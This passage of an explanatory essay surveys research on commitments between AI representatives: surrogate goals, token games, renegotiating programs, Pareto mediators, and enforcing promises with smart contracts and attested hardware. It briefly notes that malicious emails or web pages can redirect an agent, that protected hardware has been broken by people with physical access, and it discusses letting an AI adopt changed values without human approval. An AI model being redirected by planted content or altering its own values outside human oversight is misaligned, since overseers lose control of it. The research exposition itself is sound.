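To test whether language models can behave this way, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured how closely a model's responses to the two matched. Two methods worked far better than explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt. These were training the model further on suitable examples and splitting the task into three separate queries. The first query detects a surrogate threat, the second translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and the third responds to the translation. The last query leaves out the original threat, so the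 model can't reason that burning money does its principal no harm. The three-query method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026.

Even a perfect surrogate goal only works if Alice believes that Bob's representative has it.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Altered goals are hard to detect. Suppose that in the desert dispute Alice secretly tells her representative that a clash is worth 1, so it always demands the desert. An honest representative would sometimes demand it too, so Bob can't tell from a single demand that she has cheated. He would have to examine how her representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this much transparency is sometimes possible, but not when the decision takes place in the minds of people with a stake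 in it.

They propose a method that needs only verification afterwards. A *token game* is a game of mere announcements whose results the players have agreed to turn into real actions. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a set of tokens and on a rule that assigns real actions, or a lottery over real actions, to each pair of tokens.
2. Each privately writes down a token, and they reveal them at the same moment.
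3. They do what the rule prescribes.

Everyone can see the tokens, the rule and the actions, so a court can punish a breach, or a player who cheats can lose their reputation. Cryptography can stop either player from changing a token after seeing the other's, and can make the lotteries fair. Nobody needs a false goal, so Alice and Bob can play the token game themselves or leave it to representatives that share their real goals.

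The 2025 paper's example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. By default, each country claims only the disputed part. If both simply announce their claims, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets -10. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated action. Yet if both countries claim all of it and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and -1, a higher total than any default outcome.

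The token game uses these otherwise useless outcomes to turn every default payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The country that would have won 5 still averages 5, from a lottery that gives it 8 two times in three and -1 otherwise. The same lottery gives the loser 2 instead of 0. Two announcements are now worth 3.2 each, and a clash is worth -4. (The paper's own table puts the clash at -5.5, which doesn't fit its formula. An even chance of 2 and -10 gives the correct -4.)

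### Chicken with Concede, cell by cell

Payments between the players allow more improvements of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add an action to Chicken that lets Bob concede. If he takes it, Alice gets 8 and he gets 0, whatever she does.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

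Bob always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so he will never concede by default. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6. If Alice can bind herself to compensate him, they can share the difference. They agree to play a token game with two tokens, "dare" and "swerve", and the following rule.

| Alice's token, Bob's token | What they really do | Alice pays Bob | New payoffs | Default payoffs |
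|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | Bob concedes | 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | Bob concedes | 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | Bob concedes | 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare, dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | 0 | -2, -2 on average | -9, -9 |

Every default payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so 5 stays at 5, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3 and -9 becomes -2. This is a rescaling, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken. In both games, for example, a driver who wants the highest average payoff should dare whenever the other driver's chance of daring is below one in six.

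Alice and Bob can now agree without settling whose expectation is wrong, although they still can't both be right. Alice expected 4.2 from the original game, so she expects 0.5 × 4.2 + 2.5 = 4.6 from the token game. Bob expects 4.6 too. Anyone who expects less than 5 from the original game expects to gain from the token game, and nobody can expect more than 5.

Under the agreement, two "dare" tokens still lead to a real crash five times in twelve. Alice and Bob can't promise to swerve in that case, because daring would then carry no risk and the token game would no longer have the structure of Chicken. They have to bind themselves to a possible crash that neither will want when the time comes.

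### Burning utility, payments and outside bettors

This solution isn't available if Bob can't concede. In ordinary Chicken, the outcomes worth (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all Pareto efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave them unchanged. It must also convert each payoff v to mv + b, with m and b constant for each player. If this formula leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged, including the -9 for a crash. Therefore, no token game that relies on lotteries alone can help.

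Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three further abilities that might help. One is agreeing to *burn utility*, meaning that a player destroys some of their own payoff after certain tokens. This can help because the new game has to match the old one's structure exactly, and sometimes every way of raising Alice's payoff also raises Bob's by too much. Bob can then burn the excess. In two-player games, however, burning never allows an improvement for both players if ordinary token games offer none, and it doesn't help in ordinary Chicken.

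Representatives can do more with payments, because an outcome has to stay fixed only if no other outcome has a higher total payoff. Suppose Alice values winning at 6 instead of 5. Her victory then has a total of 7, the highest of any outcome. With payments, a token game can turn each of her payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 while leaving Bob's unchanged. A crash would then be worth -6 to her and -9 to him. Only Alice gains, but Bob is never worse off. In ordinary Chicken, even payments can't help because every outcome except the crash has the same total of 6.

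An outside bettor can. Alice and Bob proceed as follows:

1. They issue a certificate that pays its holder 24 if both tokens are "dare" and nothing otherwise.
2. They sell it to someone with no part in the game and split the price.
3. They reveal their tokens. If both are "dare", they really swerve, which gives them a total of 6, and then pay the holder 24. This leaves them with -9 each, exactly what a crash would have cost. After any other tokens, they act as the tokens indicate.

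Each outcome is now worth its default value plus half the sale price, so the structure is the same and nobody crashes. A bettor who expects each driver to dare one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, values the certificate at 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If Alice and Bob get this price and the bettor is right about the odds, their combined average rises from 16/3 to 6, the most they can get in Chicken.

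The scheme is insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out if things go badly. The sale must not affect how they play. They mustn't make other commitments before selling, or they could raise the price by binding themselves to be reckless. The bettor must have no way to influence them, and the price must stay hidden until they have played, so that neither player learns from it what the other is likely to do. Unlike the players, the bettor has to estimate probabilities and might lose money.

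Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the scheme works in almost any game that has room for improvement, provided that at least one bettor thinks every possible outcome has a real chance of occurring. But they also assume that players can transfer unlimited amounts of payoff without loss. Two drivers might not have 24 to pay, and governments would find it even harder to pay the full cost of a war they had avoided.

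### How common are safe improvements?

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives percentages of all 350,000 games. Its last column shows the share of games in which both players could gain but they prefer different improvements.

| Method | Some safe improvement exists | Both players can gain | Their favourites differ |
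|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| One fixed agreement, with payments | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Altered goals | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Altered goals, with payments | 12.1 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |

Token games with payments are far ahead of everything else in the first column, but in most of those games only one player can gain, as in the version of Chicken where Alice values winning at 6. If both players have to gain, token games with payments are only slightly ahead of altered goals with payments. Someone who gains nothing might still agree, since they also lose nothing, but they have little reason to bother and might hold out for a share.

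The results also depend on which actions the representatives refuse to take. When the researchers assumed that representatives also avoid any action that a random mixture of other actions beats, the share for token games with payments rose from 46.3% to 51.6%, and some of the other shares rose by about half. The experiment didn't include outside bettors. It used random tables of numbers rather than real disputes, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often Alice and Bob will find one that works.

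Safe improvements that use token games are also easier to find. Computers can quickly find the best one, or one as close to the best as the players like, by *linear programming*, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. Finding a safe improvement with altered goals is *NP-complete*, so no known method stays fast as games get larger.

### Would the representatives really play both games alike?

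All these improvements, except single fixed agreements, assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for players who care only about average payoffs, because rescaling doesn't change which risks are worth taking. But payoffs alone don't determine who swerves in Chicken, so players may rely on something else. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that one equilibrium may be "focal", meaning it stands out as the natural one to expect. A different equilibrium might stand out in the token game. For example, people who resent unequal shares might swerve more readily when the loser gets 3 to the winner's 5 than when the loser gets 1.

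A game theorist would answer that the payoffs should already include any resentment. Then Alice and Bob need to know these payoffs precisely to design a token game with the right structure, and in practice they would have to guess.

In the surrogate goal experiment, a representative that had adopted the surrogate goal should have treated the two threats in each scenario as equally bad. Telling a language model this was not enough to make it respond to them alike, but training or translation brought the responses much closer together. Developers may therefore have to build the assumption into a representative and test whether it holds.

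Small failures wouldn't necessarily ruin the agreement. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each driver dares one time in six and gets an average payoff of 2.67. If each dares with probability q in the token game from Chicken with Concede, the average is 4 − 6q², which is higher than 2.67 unless q rises above 0.47, nearly three times the original rate. But this argument relies on probabilities, which safe improvements were meant to avoid. A driver certain of winning without a deal could lose under one if the other driver became more daring.

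### Choosing among safe improvements

Alice and Bob may find several safe improvements and disagree about which to adopt. In Chicken with Concede, they could use 0.5v + 2.5, add 1 to every payoff, or add 2 to Alice's payoffs and nothing to Bob's. Lotteries and payments can produce all three.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | 0.5v + 2.5 for both | Add 1 for both | Add 2 for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
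| Alice wins | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Bob wins | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |
| Crash | -9, -9 | -2, -2 | -8, -8 | -7, -9 |

Alice prefers the last column to adding 1 for both, and Bob has the opposite preference. Their preferences also depend on what they expect to happen without a deal. A driver who expects 4.2 would get 5.2 by adding 1 and only 4.6 from the formula 0.5v + 2.5, while a driver who fears a crash may prefer the formula. Alice and Bob could argue over which option to choose, much as they would have argued over who should swerve.

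Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how severe such conflicts are in their random games. They valued each improvement by its average gain over all possible default outcomes, and looked at games where the players preferred different improvements. With token games and payments, when one player got their favourite improvement, the other received only 9% of the most they could have gained. With altered goals and no payments, the other received 46%. Payments make the conflict worse because they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

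Compromise looks more promising. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard formula that maximises the product of the two players' gains, gave each player an average of 62% of their maximum gain with token games and payments, and 82% with altered goals alone. These figures assume that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other, but real principals have private expectations and reason to misstate them. If they fail to agree, they can still play the original game, so they do no worse than the default outcome unless either side has bound itself to something harsher.

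### Does knowing about the improvement change the default?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, has published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. One of the main concerns in the agenda is that people may bargain harder if they know conflict will be less harmful, just as insured people may take more risks. If Alice expects a token game to make crashes less harmful, she might choose a more reckless representative. Bob might foresee this and refuse to take part.

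The Center's researchers consider two conditions that could reassure Bob. *Participation independence* requires Alice to demand the same amount as if Bob had refused the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires her to demand the same amount as if she had known in advance that he would refuse. Suppose Alice expects Bob to take part and binds her representative to demand 60% of a resource whether he does or not. She meets the first condition, but she fails the second if she would have demanded 50% had she known he would refuse. The Center has not settled which condition Bob should insist on.

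If Alice knew in advance that her representative would have a surrogate goal, it would matter whether she gave it that goal before or after its demands were set. If she gives it the goal first and then lets it decide how hard to bargain, it has reason to be careful, because it cares about the threats it may provoke. If she sets its demands first, she can be more aggressive, because she knows that any threats will target something she doesn't value.

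The agenda also discusses what Oesterheld has called a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. A safe improvement on Chicken is better than playing Chicken by default, but it may not be better than every other commitment. Alice might do better by throwing out her steering wheel first. One response is to start from whatever programs the principals would have submitted and let these renegotiate bad outcomes, as in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper also considers principals who can prove what they would have done by default and commit to act on it.

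The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but it worries that early decisions could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans who could approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human, and argues this would add little risk. The risk might be larger, because the system would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

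The Center plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. So far, it has only informal evidence that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even when given a good deal of background material.

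## Would self-interested principals let their representatives renegotiate bad outcomes?

The improvements in the last section mostly require Alice and Bob to agree in advance on a new game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé drop this requirement. Each principal independently writes the program they expect to serve them best, and may be quite wrong about what the other will submit.

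Programs that read each other's code can still clash under these conditions. In Chicken, suppose winning is worth 5, losing 1, both swerving 3 and a crash -9. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob's program swerves against the program "always dare" and dares against every other program, and a 20% chance that it always dares. If she submits "always dare", she averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (-9) = 2.2. If she submits anything else, Bob's program dares in both cases and she gets at most 1, so she submits "always dare". If Bob believes the same about her program, he also submits "always dare", and they crash.

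Each program was the best choice given its principal's beliefs, although the beliefs were wrong. Game theorists call this a *subjective equilibrium*.

### Renegotiating programs

A renegotiating program consists of an ordinary program, used as the default, and a rule that replaces wasteful outcomes with ones better for both sides.

```
RenegotiatingProgram(opponent), with a default program and a replacement rule:
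    if the opponent is not a renegotiating program:
        do what my default program does against it
    work out what the two default programs would do against each other
    if my rule and the opponent's rule both give the same better outcome:
        play my part of the better outcome
    otherwise: play my part of the original outcome
```

Suppose Alice and Bob both use "always dare" as the default, and both rules replace a crash with both drivers swerving.

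1. Each program reads the other and finds that it renegotiates.
2. Each works out that the two defaults would crash, for -9 each.
3. Each finds that the two rules give the same replacement.
4. Both swerve, and Alice and Bob get 3 each.

A renegotiated outcome can be better without being peaceful. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They renegotiate to a struggle for control without the device.

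### What does Alice risk by allowing it?

The table compares Alice's payoffs from "always dare" with and without renegotiation. Her rule replaces a crash with both swerving.

| Bob's program | Without renegotiation | With renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves against her default | 5 | 5 |
| Dares and doesn't renegotiate | -9 | -9 |
| Dares and proposes a different replacement | -9 | -9 |
| Dares and proposes that both swerve | -9 | 3 |

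She never does worse, and in the last row she gains 12. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that adding renegotiation never leaves a principal worse off, whichever program she might consider. If principals renegotiate whenever they expect to lose nothing by it, they will all submit renegotiating programs.

The proof assumes that Alice is certain Bob's program won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't end up renegotiating, his must treat hers exactly as it would treat the default program inside hers. The researchers find it implausible that anyone would write a program that breaks this rule, but a program can break it by accident. If Bob's program recognises "always dare" by comparing texts, it won't recognise the same program inside a longer one, so it will dare and Alice will get -9 instead of 5. She can safely allow renegotiation only if she expects his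 program to examine the default inside hers.

### Agreeing on a replacement

Even if both programs renegotiate, their rules may not match. Alice might want to replace a crash with a win for her, and Bob with a win for him. Then neither replacement takes effect, and they crash.

In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's solution, each program lists every outcome it would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Alice and Bob must use the same rule, but they have little reason to disagree about which one, because a principal who dislikes the rule can change their program's list to get the same result. The researchers compare choosing a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

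Alice's program can safely accept outcomes that give Bob no more than he would get by giving in completely. In Chicken, giving in to a driver who dares is worth 1. After a crash, her list therefore contains the outcomes that give Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1, and his list contains those that give her exactly 1 and him at least 1. In the diagram, A marks outcomes on her list, B marks outcomes on his, and the star marks the outcome on both. Dots mark efficient outcomes on neither list.

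```
Bob's payoff

 5    B
 4    B    .
 3    B         .
 2    B              .
 1    *    A    A    A    A

      1    2    3    4    5    Alice's payoff
```

The lists overlap at one point, so Alice and Bob each get 1 instead of -9.

Alice's list has to depend on Bob's program. Suppose that, against one program Bob might use, renegotiation would have ended with 2 for her and 0 for him. If her list always included the outcome that gives each of them 1, the shared rule might pick that instead, and she would get 1 less. So her program first computes where renegotiation would otherwise have ended. In this case it adds only outcomes that give her at least 2 and Bob exactly 1.

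### The floor, and nothing above it

The star in the diagram is the *Pareto meet minimum*, a name that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé take from the economist Matthew Rabin. It gives each principal the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In Chicken, every outcome except a crash is efficient. The worst of these for Alice is the one where she swerves and Bob dares, which gives her 1. Bob also gets 1 when the roles are reversed, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 each.

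The drivers need a lottery to average a payoff of 1 each, because no single pair of actions gives both of them 1. They can do it by really crashing one time in six and otherwise both swerving, since 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × (-9) = 1. Any other lottery with these averages has the same chance of a crash, because the two drivers' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash.

The researchers prove that each principal does at least as well, by their own estimate, with a program that accepts outcomes down to the floor. If everyone uses such a program, nobody gets less than the floor. Rabin had found the same floor for players who talk before a game and know each other's strategies, but here the principals can be wrong about each other. The proof does need several other assumptions:

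- The principals commit at the same time, know all the payoffs, and can read each other's programs exactly.
- Each ignores the possibility that their own choice is evidence about the other's, so the result may not apply to agents who cooperate because they think alike.
- Each is certain that the other's program won't respond to the longer list by dropping outcomes it would otherwise have accepted.
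- Each accepts extra outcomes when they expect to lose nothing by it.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never makes the shared rule pick something worse for anyone.

The floor's value depends on how bad conflict is. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the floor rules out annihilation, but it doesn't prevent many ordinary wars. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 and each expects 0.4 from fighting over it. The worst efficient outcome for either state is giving up the whole territory and getting 0. Both expect to do better than this floor by fighting, so it doesn't prevent war, even though an even split would give each 0.5.

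Renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything better than the floor. Suppose Alice expects Bob's program to accept outcomes worth up to 4.9 to her. She can then hold out for 4.9, which leaves him 1.1, so her program accepts nothing worth more than 1.1 to him. If Bob reasons the same way, the best outcome both programs accept gives them 1.1 each, when they could have had 3 each. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that this can happen even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and improve on the outcome every time.

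### Does a safety net make the other side bolder?

If renegotiating programs offer only the floor as a fallback, Bob has one less reason to bargain harder. Suppose Alice's program dares and offers to settle any clash at 3 each. Bob gets 1 by swerving and 3 by daring, so her offer rewards him for daring. If she offers only the floor, he gets 1 either way.

But Bob also loses nothing by holding out. He might settle for 2 if the alternative is a crash, but insist on 4 if the alternative is 1. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published program encourages this, because it offers the floor to any opponent that uses the same procedure, however aggressively that opponent bargains. Lukas Finnveden raised this objection, which undermines the assumption that Bob's program won't drop outcomes when given a longer list. In a 2026 update, Macé and colleagues call their original argument "pretty questionable"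 as a result.

The proposed repair is for Alice's program to offer the floor only if Bob's program accepts at least as much from her as it would have without the offer. If his program held out for more because of the floor, it would not get the floor. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not formally confirmed that it works, and Macé and colleagues call it promising but are not very confident in it. Alice's program would also have to determine what Bob's would have done against a different opponent, which is possible in principle when programs can read each other in full but much harder with neural networks.

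Bob might also use a crude test to decide how much to demand, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni lists this as an open problem, because someone who refuses to renegotiate could use the test to identify more accommodating opponents and demand more from them.

Even the conditional offer leaves a further difficulty. It deters Bob from being bolder only towards opponents who offer a safety net, but he could choose a bolder default towards everyone because he expects most opponents to offer one. If both drivers are certain that a clash will end at the floor, Chicken becomes this game:

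| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice dares** | 5, 1 | 1, 1 |

Daring is now at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does. If both dare for this reason, they get 1 each, less than the 2.67 they average in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that Alice gains from a safety net given what she expects Bob to submit. It doesn't show that both are better off when everyone has one. In the terms of the last section, the programs meet participation independence but can still fail foreknowledge independence.

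### Revealing the default

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a simpler arrangement, *default-conditional commitment*, in which players prove what they would have done by default and bind themselves to act on it. A player's default might be checkable because, for example, everyone knows she planned to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

Alice and Bob could then agree to both swerve if both would have dared, and otherwise to do what they would have done anyway. A token game can't achieve this in ordinary Chicken without an outside bettor. Here the players have already made their choices, so the replacement can be any outcome that is better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a safe improvement of this kind exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient, and that computers can find one quickly.

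Sometimes only one player needs to reveal her default. In the earlier example of two robots that share a resource, Alice could bind her robot not to steal and to choose the project it would have chosen by default. The table gives one set of payoffs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, with Alice's first.

| Alice's project, Bob's project | With theft and guarding | With Alice's commitment |
|---|---|---|
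| 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Each of Bob's payoffs rises by exactly 1, so his robot has no new reason to switch projects. Both sides gain in every row. One-sided improvements like this one are harder to find, because deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard.

Default-conditional commitments depend on defaults that the players chose before they knew about the replacement. If Alice knows that a crash will be replaced with payoffs of 3 each, she has an incentive to make "dare" look like her default. A renegotiating program has a similar weakness. Bob can read the default in Alice's code and work out what it would do, but he can't tell whether she would have submitted it without renegotiation.

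### One mediator for everyone

Alice and Bob could instead hand their decisions to the same system. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose one that works as follows:

1. Each principal submits an intended action and chooses whether to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what everyone would get from the intended actions.
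3. If at least two principals delegate, it looks for actions that give the delegators the highest total payoff without giving any of them less than in step 2. It can't change anyone else's action.

Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to overfish the lake and both delegate. The mediator has both boats keep to the modest catch, and each person gets 2. If Bob withdraws, the mediator changes nothing, so both overfish and get 0. Neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

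With two principals, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. If only one delegates, nothing changes, and if both do, each gets at least what their intended actions would have given them. McAleer and colleagues also prove that when both delegate in an equilibrium where neither randomizes, their total payoff is at least as high as in any equilibrium of the original game where neither randomizes. But one principal may still do worse than in their favourite equilibrium.

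With three or more principals, a principal can do better by not delegating. The mediator guarantees delegators at least what they would get if nobody delegated, but a principal who stays out while the others delegate might get more than that.

#### Improving or punishing

Earlier proposals used what McAleer and colleagues call a *punishing mediator*. If everyone delegates, it chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff. Otherwise, it uses the delegators to hurt those who stayed out. AgreementBot makes a similar threat, and in theory it can persuade everyone to delegate. But if even one person refuses, the delegators have to carry out the punishment, which lowers their own payoffs too.

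The researchers tested both mediators on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In random games with two players and two actions each, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto Mediator's total payoff. It fell further behind as they added players or actions, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it. In another game, each agent had to pick a partner who also picked them. The Pareto Mediator paired up leftover agents, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.

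A more realistic test used Yelp ratings to simulate diners choosing among 300 restaurants, each with room for up to ten of them. If any diner refused to delegate, the punishing mediator sent all the delegators to a restaurant a holdout had chosen. The Pareto Mediator moved delegators only to restaurants they would like at least as much as their own choice. When the ratings fully captured the diners' tastes, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. When private tastes that the mediator couldn't see mattered more than the ratings, it did much better than the planner, because diners could decline to delegate.

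The last test was a video game in which two agents eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Agents always learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator and earned much more than without it. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. When one agent tried it, the other usually hadn't, and both did badly.

These learners try things at random, which works especially badly under a mediator that needs everyone to delegate at once. Principals who could talk beforehand might do better with the punishing mediator. The video game also didn't test the guarantee that makes the Pareto Mediator attractive. When both agents delegated, the mediator followed a policy trained to maximise their combined reward, without checking that each did at least as well as by acting alone.

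#### One mediator or two representatives?

A shared mediator avoids the problem of matching replacements. Suppose both drivers in Chicken intend to dare and both delegate. If the mediator has them both swerve, each gets 3, well above the floor of 1. The drivers also don't need to read each other's code.

But the mediator's rule doesn't determine this outcome. The payoffs total 6 whether both drivers swerve, Alice wins or Bob wins, and both drivers prefer any of these outcomes to a crash. Whoever programs the mediator to break the tie decides who wins. Separate representatives guarantee less, but they don't give a third party this power. McAleer and colleagues warn that central solutions concentrate power and are vulnerable to malicious attacks. Voluntary delegation limits the danger, although staying out is a poor option for a driver who would crash without the mediator.

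A mediator also has to know how much the principals value each outcome, and it rewards daring much as a safety net does. If Bob delegates and intends to dare, Alice gets 1 if she intends to swerve, but 3 if she delegates and intends to dare. Her intending to dare does no harm if both delegate, but if Bob dares without delegating, they crash.

Finally, Alice and Bob must be sure that the mediator follows its stated rule and favours neither of them. They only have to check one system instead of two, but if it is corrupt, neither has their own representative to fall back on.

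## How can a representative's commitment be verified in practice?

The theory assumes that Alice's and Bob's programs can read each other. Today's AI agents mostly run on language models, and no one can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, because no part of them states a rule such as "match the other boat's catch". Bob could test a copy of Alice's model, but it might behave differently in a situation he didn't try.

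A representative's conduct also depends on its instructions and what it reads while it works, not just its weights. Alice could leave the weights unchanged and instruct the model to overfish. Even if her instructions are honest, a malicious email or web page can redirect the model, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. They add that training makes an agent more likely to respect an agreement but does not guarantee it.

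Enforcing the promise outside the model avoids this problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model surrounded by ordinary software that turns its outputs into actions. A short program in that software can block any action that would break the promise. Suppose a model steers Alice's boat, and a computerised lock controls the winch for the nets. Once the boat holds a modest catch, the lock stops the winch unless a trusted record shows that Bob's boat has overfished.

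Bob now has to check that the lock's program does what Alice says it does, that this program is the one running on her boat, and that neither she nor the model can bypass it. He no longer has to understand the model itself. Each of the available technologies helps with some of this.

### Courts, escrow and smart contracts

A legal contract relies on verification afterwards. Bob doesn't need to know how Alice's representative works, because he can sue her if it overfishes. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that people have long cooperated in this way without knowing one another's intentions. The law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person that can be liable for a breach, but the people and companies behind it may be.

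To rely on the courts, Bob has to trust them, and he needs evidence of a breach, a defendant the courts can reach, and a harm that money can repair. The evidence is often hard to get. Stephenson and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements protect inventors poorly because an inventor would have to monitor every possible use of the idea to detect a breach.

Escrow lets Bob verify Alice's commitment in advance, but he must trust the third party holding her money to judge correctly whether she has kept her promise. The third party must also refuse bribes, unlike the one in Schelling's house sale.

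A *smart contract* can replace the third party for some purposes. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by a network of computers. Anyone can read the program, and the network runs it automatically once its conditions are met. It can hold money and release it according to a rule, so Alice and Bob need to trust the network and the code rather than one another or a clerk. A mistake in the code may be as hard to undo as the commitment itself.

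A smart contract controls only what happens on its blockchain, so someone has to report the catch from the lake. Suppose Alice and Bob each pay a deposit, which they lose if a sensor on their boat reports a large catch. In the original dilemma, a player gains 1 by overfishing, whatever the other does. If the sensor were always accurate, any deposit above 1 would therefore make overfishing the worse choice.

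Suppose the sensor detects only 80% of large catches and wrongly reports 5% of modest ones. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 75 percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. At that deposit, honest fishers lose about 0.07 on average to false reports. The contract should send forfeited deposits to someone other than Bob, because otherwise he would have a reason to tamper with Alice's sensor.

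### Protected hardware

Deposits make cheating expensive, but the lock is meant to make it impossible. For this, Bob has to know which program controls the winch. Some processors include a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter the program running inside it. *Remote attestation* then lets someone far away check what that program is:

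1. When the software starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. Bob checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code he has read.

This tells Bob which program is running. He still has to judge from the code whether it keeps Alice's promise, which is feasible for a short program such as the lock.

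Attestation is also useful for neural networks, because a fingerprint can cover a model's weights, instructions and surrounding software. Alice and Bob could then confirm that they are using exact copies of the same system, as CliqueBot requires.

Alice can stop a program on protected hardware by cutting the power, so the winch should move only when it receives a signal from the lock. Switching off the lock then also stops the fishing. A promise to pay is harder to secure this way, because a machine can't send a payment while it is off. The money has to be held elsewhere, for instance in a smart contract.

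#### When the hardware fails

Bob has to trust the manufacturer, its keys and the design of the processor. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some kinds of protected hardware, for example by intercepting the traffic between the processor and its memory. This is a serious problem for a lock on Alice's boat, because she has physical access to the machine and a reason to tamper with it. When the software that makes the decision can run anywhere, a neutral data centre would be safer, though both sides would then have to trust its staff.

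Stephenson and colleagues accept that such hardware is imperfect and ask how valuable a secret it can protect. They propose splitting the secret among machines from several providers, so that a certain number of them must collude to steal it. The secret is safe if its value is low enough, given the chance of detection and the penalty for theft.

For example, suppose the chance of detecting a provider's theft is one half. If one provider holds the whole secret, stealing it is profitable only if the secret is worth more than the penalty. Suppose instead that three providers must collude and detecting any one of them exposes them all. They escape detection one time in eight, and each gets a third of the secret's value. Theft is then profitable only if the secret is worth more than 21 times the penalty each would face.

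This calculation assumes that the three chances of detection are independent. If the same undetectable attack works on all three machines, splitting the secret offers much less protection.

#### Do models respond sensibly to attestation?

Even sound hardware won't help if the representatives misjudge it. In the scheme by Stephenson and colleagues, the inventor's agent has to recognise that it can safely reveal the secret. But a language model can't sense where it is running and has to rely on its input.

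*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. Each model answered five times for every combination of ten inventions and four sets of evidence, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

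| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in protected hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in protected hardware, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in protected hardware, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is in protected hardware, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

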